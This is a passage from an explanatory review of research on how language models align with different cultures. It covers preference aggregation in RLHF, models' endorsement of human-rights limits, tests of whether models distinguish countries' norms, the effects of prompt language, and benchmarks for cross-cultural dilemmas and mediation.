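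Dividing people into groups differently can also change the default. Giving A and B equal weight gives an average of 55%. If a researcher splits A into two regions with identical opinions and weights all three groups equally, the average rises to 63%. That split doesn't affect the worst-case rule, but adding any group with extreme views changes the rule's result a lot. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) warns that an apparent gain for the worst-off group depends partly on which group is worst off and how many groups the researchers defined.

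Real groups also overlap. A user may be Malaysian, Christian and elderly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that finding the best policy for each group separately is not enough, because this user can receive only one policy.

### The rule inside preference training

Developers commonly shape a chat model's default answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and rarely set them by hand for each question. In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

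In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group gives. Suppose 70% of the feedback comes from A and everyone prefers the reply that agrees with their own opinion. The reward model learns that people prefer yes 65% of the time, the same figure as under squared error. The weights depend on who gives feedback rather than who uses the product, so if A supplied 95% of the feedback, the figure would be 77.5% even if half of the users came from B.

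The last step of training can turn this average into something close to winner-takes-all. Training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to say yes and no, the best odds of yes to no are

(0.65 ÷ 0.35)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the model outputs "yes" 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, it outputs "yes" 99.8% of the time, which is 20 points too high for A and 70 points too high for B.

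Chakraborty and colleagues also prove an "impossibility result" for training with a single reward. The minimum loss for a group grows as its share of the feedback shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In an experiment, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. With equal numbers in each group, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. Accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

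Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward model for each group and repeatedly improves the chat model for whichever group is worst off. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the resulting replies better than the original model's 57.5% of the time on the first group's criteria and 60% on the second's. Training with a single reward on the ten-to-one data gave 55.1% and 45.1%. The larger group lost nothing here, whereas A loses 25 points under the worst-case rule in the meeting example. Groups can gain together when their wishes are compatible. In another experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both. A plain answer can't satisfy both groups if one wants a yes and the other wants a no.

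Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared such rules in *APPA*, using questions from the Pew surveys, with countries as the groups, and American opinion data. One rule averaged the groups' rewards and another used only the lowest. Their own rule gives more weight to groups that the model has matched poorly so far. For example, if two countries have running scores of 0.8 and 0.7, the second gets 73% of the weight. Their rule improved the match with the worst-off group by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most cases gave a better overall match than using only the lowest reward. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the targets were another model's predictions of the survey answers.

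#### When there are more than two answers

RLHF resembles an election when there are three or more possible replies. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that the usual training method ranks replies much as a Borda count does. In a Borda count with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last.

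Suppose 60% of the people giving feedback come from A and would rather correct the manager at once than do so privately, and would rather do that than stay silent. The other 40% come from B and prefer a private word, then silence, then immediate correction. The average points are:

- private word: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- immediate correction: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- silence: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The private word wins the Borda count, although 60% prefer immediate correction to both alternatives. A Borda count tends to favour a compromise that few people strongly dislike, while majority rule would give culture A its first choice. The compromise may well be better advice from a model that serves both cultures.

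The Borda result also depends on which replies people are asked to rank. Without silence as an option, immediate correction would win by 0.6 to 0.4. So a developer could change the winner by adding or removing a reply that nobody ranks first.

An and colleagues designed training objectives that imitate other voting rules. One is Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins and would choose immediate correction here. They tested the objectives on synthetic data, and their proofs describe the ideal result of training rather than what a real run achieves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failures to expect from Borda-like training. A large group may be dissatisfied because averaging dilutes its strong preferences, and a small group's rare but important preferences may vanish.

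### Norms that restrict rights

All of these rules treat every answer as permissible. But some norms restrict other people's rights, such as the view that the state should punish anyone who leaves the majority religion. No way of averaging opinions can settle whether a model should represent such norms, because that is a moral question.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, measured how strongly current models endorse government limits on human rights. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government limits one of 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The scenarios varied in severity and in whether there was an emergency, and translation brought the total to 1,152 across eight languages. Eleven models responded in their own words, and GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 (strongly rejects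 the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. The largest gap was for GPT-3.5, an old model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The study had no survey answers from China or India, so it can't show whether the models matched opinion in either country. Its only human comparison was with four people who rated 20 scenarios, and most models endorsed restrictions more than those four people did. The language gap is hard for either side of the dispute to defend. A universal minimum should not change with the language of the question, and following local norms would require evidence of what those norms are.

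Instructions had an even larger effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average scores under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B went from 2.27 without instructions to almost 5 when defending government authority, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4. Gemma did better by the standard of steerable pluralism, because it adopted the requested viewpoint, but Claude did better by the standard of a fixed minimum of rights.

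The case for a universal minimum is that a culture's measured norm is usually its majority's norm, and rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. If most people in a society would punish someone for leaving the dominant religion, a model that adopts the average opinion sides against that person, who belongs to the same society. Sorensen and colleagues likewise see it as a weakness of distributional pluralism that a model may repeat common but harmful opinions, and they suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers.

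The opposing argument is that any such minimum reflects the views of the people who set it. When the United Nations adopted the Declaration, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations of rights vary between cultures and that their framework mainly reflects the Declaration. They call for tests based on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which lists duties to family and community as well as rights, and on the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. They found similar patterns with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights, but testing against a European treaty doesn't resolve this objection.

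The models' replies give the objection some support. All the models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and social security, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. The Declaration does not rank these rights. A developer who relied on how a model already treats human rights could therefore be enforcing one political tradition's priorities as if they were universal.

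Wu and Bodhwani recommend separating describing a norm from acting on it, which would resolve some of the disagreement. A model can accurately report that most people in a country want to punish those who leave their religion, without recommending the punishment or helping to carry it out. Omitting this information would only make the model a worse source on that country.

The dispute remains for advice and decisions, and a short list of protected rights is easier to defend than a long one. The African Charter, the ASEAN declaration and the Universal Declaration all prohibit torture and slavery, so a minimum based on what they share is harder to criticize as Western. But it would leave out many of the most disputed rights, including some that religious minorities depend on.

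## Testing whether a model tells countries apart

A model that adapts its answers to each user's culture needs to know how cultures differ, and a high score for every country doesn't establish that it does. Suppose people in three countries rate how appropriate three behaviours are, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, with these average ratings:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
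| Talking at a party | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Kissing in a park | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Shouting at a funeral | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

A model that gives the same answers (2, 0 and −2) for every country still correlates perfectly with the ratings in B and at 0.96 with those in A and C. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the ranking that the countries share.

To test whether a model can tell the countries apart, researchers compare its estimates for one behaviour across countries. They measure the size of the differences by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates by the standard deviation of the countries' real averages. A ratio below 1 means that the model makes the countries look too similar, which is compression. They measure the pattern of the differences, meaning which countries are stricter and which more permissive, by correlating the estimates with the real averages.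 A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as these two sets of estimates for kissing in a park show:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 has the right pattern but shrinks every difference to 40% of its real size. Model 2's differences are the right size, but it gives the ratings to the wrong countries. For example, it rates kissing in a park as acceptable in C, the strictest country. Multiplying the two figures gives the average share of a real difference that appears in the estimates, which is 0.4 for Model 1 and −0.5 for Model 2. The negative value means that Model 2's differences tend to point the wrong way.

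### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues applied both measures to the 150 scenarios and 90 societies of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They named a society and a scenario and asked each of four models to estimate the average rating that people there would give. They asked five times and averaged the replies. GPT-5's estimates showed compression, so Eriksson and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that other models would show it too, and then tested three more:

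| Model | Ratio | Ratio, corrected | Correlation | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The corrections account for chance variation in the survey, where a typical average comes from only 54 people. The corrections to the correlations also account for chance variation in the models' replies. Even after correction, the models' estimates varied about half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The correlations were also often weak, with uncorrected values below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of the scenarios, depending on the model.

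The same estimates look good within a single society. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the mean rating than 82% of the respondents did, and the other models came closer than 46% to 58% of them. The models underestimated the differences between societies but exaggerated the differences between behaviours. Across the scenarios in one society, their ratings were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the real ones, so they don't avoid the ends of the scale in general.

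#### When compression is sensible

Compression alone isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who knows little about how societies differ will make smaller errors by keeping their estimates close together. If estimates have a correlation of r with the real values, the ratio that minimises the squared error is also r. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.27, so its best ratio would be 0.27, but its actual ratio was 0.49.

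The squared error can also be compared with that of a model that gives every society the correct worldwide average. For a ratio of k, and leaving aside any error in the overall level of the ratings, the error relative to that model's is

1 + k² − 2kr.

For a scenario with exactly GPT-5's average figures, this is 1 + 0.24 − 0.26 = 0.98. The model's separate estimates for 90 societies would have only 2% less error than one number for all of them. Correcting the compression by stretching the differences to their real size, without improving the pattern, would raise the error to 1.46.

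#### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of difficulty of the 15 behaviours was similar for all four models.

The survey had also asked what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would see as its main problem. The models distinguished societies best on the behaviours that people most often called vulgar, with a correlation of 0.88 across the 15 behaviours. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models have more text to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because it rests on so few behaviours.

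Errors were also smaller for more developed societies. But these societies had less unusual norms and bigger differences between scenarios, both of which make ratings easier to predict. Once Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for these two factors, most or all of the advantage disappeared.

The survey's respondents were mostly students, while the prompt asked about people in general, and this mismatch could have lowered the correlation. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students in 54 societies and compared its predictions with the ratings of the students alone. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

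#### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the same model's ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's default ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second.

The models' default ratings were closer to the ratings they attributed to Americans than to Americans' actual ratings. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their actual ratings were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model.

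An earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), tested whether models' default answers to 144 WVS questions matched each country's answers better than the average of the human answers did. Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 didn't beat the average for any country. The other five models beat it for only a few, such as the United States and Canada. The average has an advantage because it comes from the survey itself, but it contains no information about any particular country.

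### Language as a signal of culture

When a user doesn't name a country, the language of the message is the most obvious clue. A wrong guess matters more the further apart the cultures are. Of the four languages that Rystrøm and colleagues tested, Danish and Dutch are each spoken mainly in one country, so they indicate a culture more clearly than Portuguese or English does.

Rystrøm and colleagues counted a model as biased towards the United States if, for example, its answers to Dutch prompts matched American values better than Dutch ones. Five of the six models showed this bias in Dutch and three in Danish, but none did in Portuguese, which is less clearly tied to one country. All six showed it in English, where the comparison was with English-speaking countries as a whole. Prompting in a language with one main home country therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match with that country. The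 study tested Gemma and OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results with ten countries and eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models WVS questions in English and then in the country's own language, and asked for written percentages. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the average gain without a persona was:

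| Country | English | Own language | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.028 |
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.024 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.023 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.020 |
| Russia | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.018 |
| Brazil | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.016 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.008 |
| Argentina | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| Chile | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.006 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.001 |

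Changing the language also usually helped when the prompt already named the country. For China, persona prompts averaged 0.836 in English and 0.859 in Chinese. But in 2023, Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring one model's answers closer to the speakers' opinions. The later study used newer models and another way of collecting answers, either of which could explain the difference.

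Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, the three Spanish-speaking countries, gained very little. Liu and colleagues suggest that Spanish may steer a model towards the average opinion of all Spanish-speaking countries, which needn't be any closer to Uruguay's than the model's default. This is plausible, but they did not compare the answers with a Spanish-speaking average. The three countries also had high scores in English, which left less room for improvement. South Korea gained no more than Argentina, although it was the only country surveyed in Korean.

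#### Bigger differences, but not always the right ones

To test whether the local language helps models tell societies apart, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT-5 and from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6, so using the local language seems to remove most of Claude's compression.

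But changing the prompt's language can shift all of a model's ratings up or down, whichever country the prompt names. If a model gives higher ratings in Turkish than in German, Turkey and Germany will seem to differ even if the model has no information about either.

To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When the questions about each country were in its own language, GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.75, compared with 0.36 in English. When the questions about all four countries were in the same language, the ratio was on average no higher than in English, so the whole increase came from using a different language for each country. The additional differences between countries were closer to the real ones for two of the four models and no closer for the other two, and none of these changes was large enough to rule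 out chance.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A score of 1 means a model fully recovered the surveyed differences between them, and 0 means it recovered none. The four models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. Across all 16 societies, the equivalent scores in English were 0.28 to 0.45. Each prompt made clear which country it was about, but the models' estimates reflected almost none of the differences between the two. This is only one pair of countries, and the Saudi survey left out kissing, the behaviour on which models usually do best.

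#### Claude in twenty languages

Developers can also study how language affects a model's answers in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample drew equally on three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values its reply had expressed. Anthropic then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tend to occur together. One scale runs from warmth to rigour. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the results would not merely reflect what people ask about in each language.

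Claude's replies in Hindi and Arabic were the warmest, with more humour, polite language and praise for the user's ideas. Its replies in English and Russian were the most rigorous, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Claude deferred to users most in Arabic and was most cautious in English. According to Anthropic, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who asked for feedback on the same business plan could therefore judge its quality differently.

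The four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after these adjustments. The technology news site The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the family under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic tested whether language biased the labels but could not fully rule this out.

The study has no human reference population, so it doesn't measure cultural alignment. Warmer replies might match what Hindi speakers expect from an adviser, or they might just give Hindi speakers less useful criticism. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, or which features of the training data cause it.

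### Sharing knowledge without losing local answers

A model should give the same answer in every language when asked what percentage of the body is water, but different answers when asked for the emergency number. Developers often try to carry knowledge from English into other languages by making a model process translations of the same sentence in a similar way. This is called cross-lingual alignment, which is different from cultural alignment.

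Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested whether this improves shared knowledge but makes local answers worse. They applied four such methods to Gemma 3 12B and evaluated it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. For shared knowledge, they used Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. For local knowledge, they used BLEnD, but removed phrases such as "in Greece" so that only the language showed which country a question was about.

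All four methods raised average accuracy on the academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but lowered it on the local ones. The largest local loss was 3.4 points, from a method that gained 1.9 points on the academic questions. The three methods that involved further training also made the model choose American or British answers to non-English questions more often.

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between questions that named the country and the same questions without the name, then added that difference to the model's activity as it answered. In one of the trained models, this raised accuracy on the local questions from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered it on the academic ones by only 0.14 points. The model therefore still contained some local knowledge that it had stopped using, just as the Llama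 model contained much more knowledge about Portugal than its answers to questions in Portuguese suggested.

This intervention worked best at layer 28 of 48, while a similar push towards English worked best at layer 20. Using both at once improved both kinds of answer. But the models with the strongest cross-lingual alignment recovered less, and Han and colleagues conclude that training had permanently erased some cultural knowledge. Their evidence for that is weaker, because another technique might recover what this one could not. The trade-off itself was measured for only one model and four methods, so it does not prove that better transfer always harms local answers. The trade-off is also separate from the loss of variety that fine-tuning can cause.

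### When names and wording pass for understanding

A model's output may also seem more culturally specific than it is. If the hero is called Li Wei in a story written in Chinese and Camille in one written in French, a reader can easily tell which country each story belongs to, even if the plots are identical.

*Beyond Surface Cues* (August 2026) audited stories and other texts that models wrote in English, French and Chinese about people in 18 occupations. Each text seemed most relevant to the culture of the language it was written in. But the original language became much harder to recognise once the researchers translated the texts and hid the names. They warn that names and wording can be mistaken for cultural understanding in tests that use several languages.

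The cross-cultural part of the audit covered 3,926 texts that contained cultural markers, only 6.6% of the texts that could have contained them. It also treated three widely used languages as stand-ins for cultures, although French and Chinese are each spoken in several countries.

### Cultures that users only hint at

In a real conversation, clues to a person's culture may be spread across many messages, and people from one culture don't all follow its customs. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) includes both features in a test of health advice for people from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese.

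They took values and related norms from profiles of each culture. One Afghan norm, for example, is that a person may hesitate to ask questions, which the profile connects with respect for authority and politeness. They then created ten imaginary people per culture and randomly assigned values to each. Someone who values both respect for authority and politeness follows the Afghan norm, someone who values neither avoids it, and someone who values only one is neutral.

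GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each person. The researchers removed direct statements of origin, such as "I am from...", but kept indirect clues, such as the greeting "Namaste" or a mention of eating halal food. The tested models then answered 52 questions from real health forums. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist of what each person would want from a reply and used it to grade the replies.

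The follow rate is the share of the norms a person keeps that the reply accommodated, and the avoid rate is the equivalent share for norms the person rejects:

| What the model received | GPT-5.2, follow | GPT-5.2, avoid | Gemini 2.5 Pro, follow | Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Conversations and advice to look for cultural clues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
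| A statement of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

Varadarajan and colleagues describe the avoid rate as resistance to stereotyping. But GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on it when given only the health question and no information about the person. Adding the earlier conversations raised its avoid rate by only 4.4 points and its follow rate by only 3.0. Most of the avoid rate must therefore come from ordinary advice that happens to suit people who reject the norms. Varadarajan and colleagues likewise attribute the gap between the two rates to a Western default in the models' advice.

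The models accommodated few norms even when the prompt stated them outright, and no model's follow rate exceeded 26.7%, so failing to notice the clues is only part of the problem. Models adapted best to the Māori personas, whose conversations contained distinctive words and customs, and worst to the Afghan ones.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and the checklists, marked the replies and was one of the five models tested. On a sample of 50 replies, its marks agreed with those of two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the marking. Also, because Varadarajan and colleagues assigned values at random, some of their imaginary people may combine beliefs that few real people hold together.

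## Testing models on conflicts between cultures

When two colleagues from different cultures ask a model together whether a junior employee should correct a manager, recognising each user's culture no longer helps. A reply that matches one culture's opinion will not match the other's, and an Overton-pluralistic reply, which presents the range of reasonable answers, leaves the colleagues to settle the question themselves.

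Neither country's survey answers can therefore serve as the answer key. Surveys like the WVS also ask people what they think in general, not what they would accept from a foreign colleague. Someone who never contradicts a manager might not mind a foreign colleague doing so.

Without an answer key, the people who write a test can decide what a good response is. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) does this, with scenarios that include negotiation during a conflict and an expected response for each. This makes scoring simple, but it relies on the test writers' judgement instead of the judgement of the people in the conflict. Researchers can also record which culture's answer a model prefers without calling any answer correct, measure whether a model's intervention changes a speaker's attitude, or ask the people on both sides whether they accept the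 answer.

### Ten answers to one dilemma

*CCD-Bench* records which answers models prefer. It takes open-ended questions from an existing test and sorts them into seven areas, including family, work and science. For each question, OpenAI's o3 model used descriptions of the values of GLOBE's ten groups of societies, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia, to write a one-sentence answer for each group. The answers do not mention the culture. Six reviewers checked that people in each group would find their group's answer reasonable and that the ten answers differed in meaning.

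Models often favour options in certain positions, so the researchers balanced the order. Each region's answer appeared equally often in each of the ten places. The models still chose the first answer slightly too often, but the effect was too small to explain the main results. Seventeen models then chose one answer to each of the 2,182 dilemmas and gave a reason. Random choice would give every region 10%:

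| Region | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

The other four regions averaged about 8%. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The Nordic answer was also the most common choice in all seven areas.

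The researchers call the models' stated reasons shallow. GLOBE describes cultures on nine dimensions, and 87.9% of the explanations mentioned at least two of them, but the same few kept recurring. The most common pair, planning for the future and rewarding achievement, appeared in about a fifth of the explanations that combined dimensions. Only 5.7% of explanations mentioned equality between men and women. (The paper's abstract puts this below 3%, but that figure is a share of all the dimensions mentioned in the combined explanations, not a share of explanations.)

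A low figure for gender equality is weak evidence of shallow reasoning, because many dilemmas about science or the arts may have nothing to do with gender. Judging the figure requires knowing how many of the dilemmas raise the issue. The count of dimensions can overstate the depth of reasoning, because a model can name two values in a sentence without weighing one against the other.

### What a preference for the Nordic answer shows

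The 10% baseline in *CCD-Bench* is the share that random choice would produce. The benchmark has no human choices to compare with the models'. If Egyptians, Poles and Swedes all liked the Nordic answers best, a 20% share for those answers would be too low rather than too high.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected this kind of human data for a different set of questions. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India the same four replies to everyday requests and asked which they preferred. Most sets included a traditional and a secular reply, or one stressing security and one stressing self-expression, along with a balanced one. In all five countries, people's preferences centred on the balanced replies, but many people leaned clearly to one side or the other. Zhang and colleagues then had 21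 models write their own replies to the same requests. In English, nearly all the replies were on the secular and self-expressive side, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. This supports the general direction of the *CCD-Bench* result, though not its size.

The ten answers may also represent their cultures poorly. A model that works from a summary such as "respects hierarchy and values loyalty to the family" may write more deferential advice than most people in the region would give. The reviewers checked whether each answer was reasonable in its region, which is a lower standard than being typical.

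Forcing a model to choose one answer hides how strong its preference is. A model that rated the Nordic answer slightly higher in every dilemma would choose it 100% of the time. Similar answers can also split the choices. Suppose that in 30% of dilemmas, a model picks an answer that recommends open discussion. If only one region's answer recommends it, that region gets all 30%, but if three regions' answers recommend slightly different forms of it, each might get 10%.

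Finally, a model may choose an answer for reasons unrelated to the culture behind it. Developers train chat models to be polite and constructive, and the Nordic answers tend to recommend equality and consensus, so models may choose them for their tone. Sub-Saharan Africa's share was slightly higher than that of the English-speaking countries, which is hard to explain if models just choose answers from the cultures that supply most of their training text. Researchers could separate tone from culture by writing a conciliatory and a blunt version of each region's answer. If the Nordic lead disappeared among the blunt versions, tone would be the better explanation.

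### Mediating between two speakers

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as mediators in short dialogues between people from different countries, whereas *CCD-Bench* presents conflicting values without people in conflict. Of the 1,661 dialogues, 1,503 are for training and 158 for testing. The scenarios are everyday disagreements based on differences in WVS answers. In one, Kelly from the United States and Omar from Mongolia are choosing a present for a friend. She wants champagne, and he wants a cashmere scarf that would make his parents proud.

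GPT-4o-mini wrote both speakers' lines. At a preselected turn, an instruction made one speaker express a dismissive or hostile attitude to cultural difference. A mediator then spoke, and GPT-4o-mini continued the conversation.

To score the result, Lee and colleagues used a model of intercultural sensitivity that Milton Bennett proposed in 1986. It has six stages:

| Score | Stage | Attitude to cultural difference |
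|---|---|---|
| 0 | Denial | Does not notice it |
| 1 | Defence | Sees it as a threat, "us" against "them" |
| 2 | Minimisation | Assumes that everyone is basically the same and treats own customs as the norm |
| 3 | Acceptance | Regards other cultures' ways as equally valid |
| 4 | Adaptation | Can see an issue from within another culture |
| 5 | Integration | Moves easily between several cultural perspectives |

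A language model judged the speaker's stage at each turn, and Lee and colleagues calculated two measures of change. One of them, trajectory AUC, is the average gain in stages over the rest of the conversation. A speaker who moves from defence to acceptance immediately and stays there scores about 2, while one who reaches acceptance halfway through scores about 1.

The other measure is a Wasserstein distance, like the one used to compare survey answers, with a minus sign if the speaker moves backwards. It uses the probabilities that the judge gives to all six stages. If the judge's probabilities change from 90% defence and 10% acceptance to 60% and 40%, defence is still the most likely stage, so trajectory AUC records no change. But 30% of the probability has moved up two stages, so the Wasserstein measure is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

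#### When to step in

Lee and colleagues also asked six models at which turn a mediator should intervene. The right turn was always between the third and the eighth, so a random guess among those six would be right 16.7% of the time. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the models to reason first, and then fine-tuned the three smallest models on the training dialogues:

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | After fine-tuning |
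|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7% | 30.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 6.3% | 96.9% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 11.3% | 18.2% | 91.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 5.7% | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 17.6% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8% | 18.9% | |

The paper's introduction reports accuracy below 33%, but two models slightly exceeded that with the direct prompt. All six models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

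Most wrong answers were too early, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the models chose early turns out of habit, without using the content of the dialogue. But the answer key counts as correct only the turn where the script inserted the hostile or dismissive remark. Kelly and Omar already disagree about the present at turn 3, and about whether their parents' pride matters, yet the key gives turn 8, so a human mediator who spoke up at turn 4 would be marked wrong.

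The models may therefore have gained from fine-tuning by learning to recognise the kind of remark that the script produces, such as "some values are just universal". Lee and colleagues checked for memorisation by retraining the models without certain scenario texts, value questions or countries. The two larger models kept at least 95% accuracy on unfamiliar texts and questions, and 79% to 84% on dialogues involving China, Canada or Japan when all three were left out of training. However, the same script produced all the dialogues, so these checks don't show that the models would recognise a conflict between real people.

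#### What to say

Without guidance, the six models' interventions had average trajectory AUCs of 0.68 to 1.44. Adding a description of the speaker's stage and a suitable strategy to the prompt raised every model's average by only 0.03 to 0.20. With this guidance, the three smallest models averaged 0.74 to 0.85, and the other three averaged 1.45 to 1.54. The benchmark's own reference interventions averaged 1.64, so the smallest models scored about half as high. The reference average includes some weak interventions, and the 41 out of 158 that beat an unguided alternative on both measures averaged 2.38.

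Comparing models before and after fine-tuning is harder, because a model that intervened too early could avoid the scripted conflict. Gemma's mistimed interventions scored 0.99 on average, compared with 0.66 for its correctly timed ones. Lee and colleagues therefore compared only dialogues where both versions of a model had intervened at the right turn. A model judge rated how well each intervention followed the recommended strategy, from 1 to 5. Llama's rating rose from 2.90 to 4.69 and Gemma's from 3.06 to 4.21, while Phi's hardly changed. The gains in trajectory AUC were between 0.06 and 0.18, small enough to be due to chance. Fine-tuning therefore taught the two larger models to follow the strategy, but the experiment doesn't show that this changed the speakers' attitudes any further.

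The ratings also fell to about 2 for the countries left out of training. This is a more serious weakness than the small loss in timing, because a mediator is most useful when it can help with cultures its developers did not plan for.

#### Speakers and judges made of software

The simulated speakers may be easier to win over than people. In the Mongolian example, Omar says at turn 8 that he sees no meaningful differences. The mediator asks what each present means to them, and Omar explains that in his culture a scarf stands for warmth and respect. The benchmark counts this as a move from denial to acceptance, although he and Kelly still haven't agreed on a present. But Omar had already said at turn 2 that a traditional Mongolian present would represent his culture and show respect, so much of his progress is a return to the view he held before the script changed it. Kelly calls champagne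 "like a universal way to toast", which sounds like minimisation, but the score covers only Omar's attitude.

Average scores stayed positive when Claude 3.5 Haiku or Qwen3 14B replaced GPT-4o-mini in various roles, so the results don't depend on a single model. Human annotators accepted 72.6% of the judge's labels for the first three stages and 73.3% of its "acceptance" labels. When comparing two interventions, they preferred the higher-scoring one 72% of the time.

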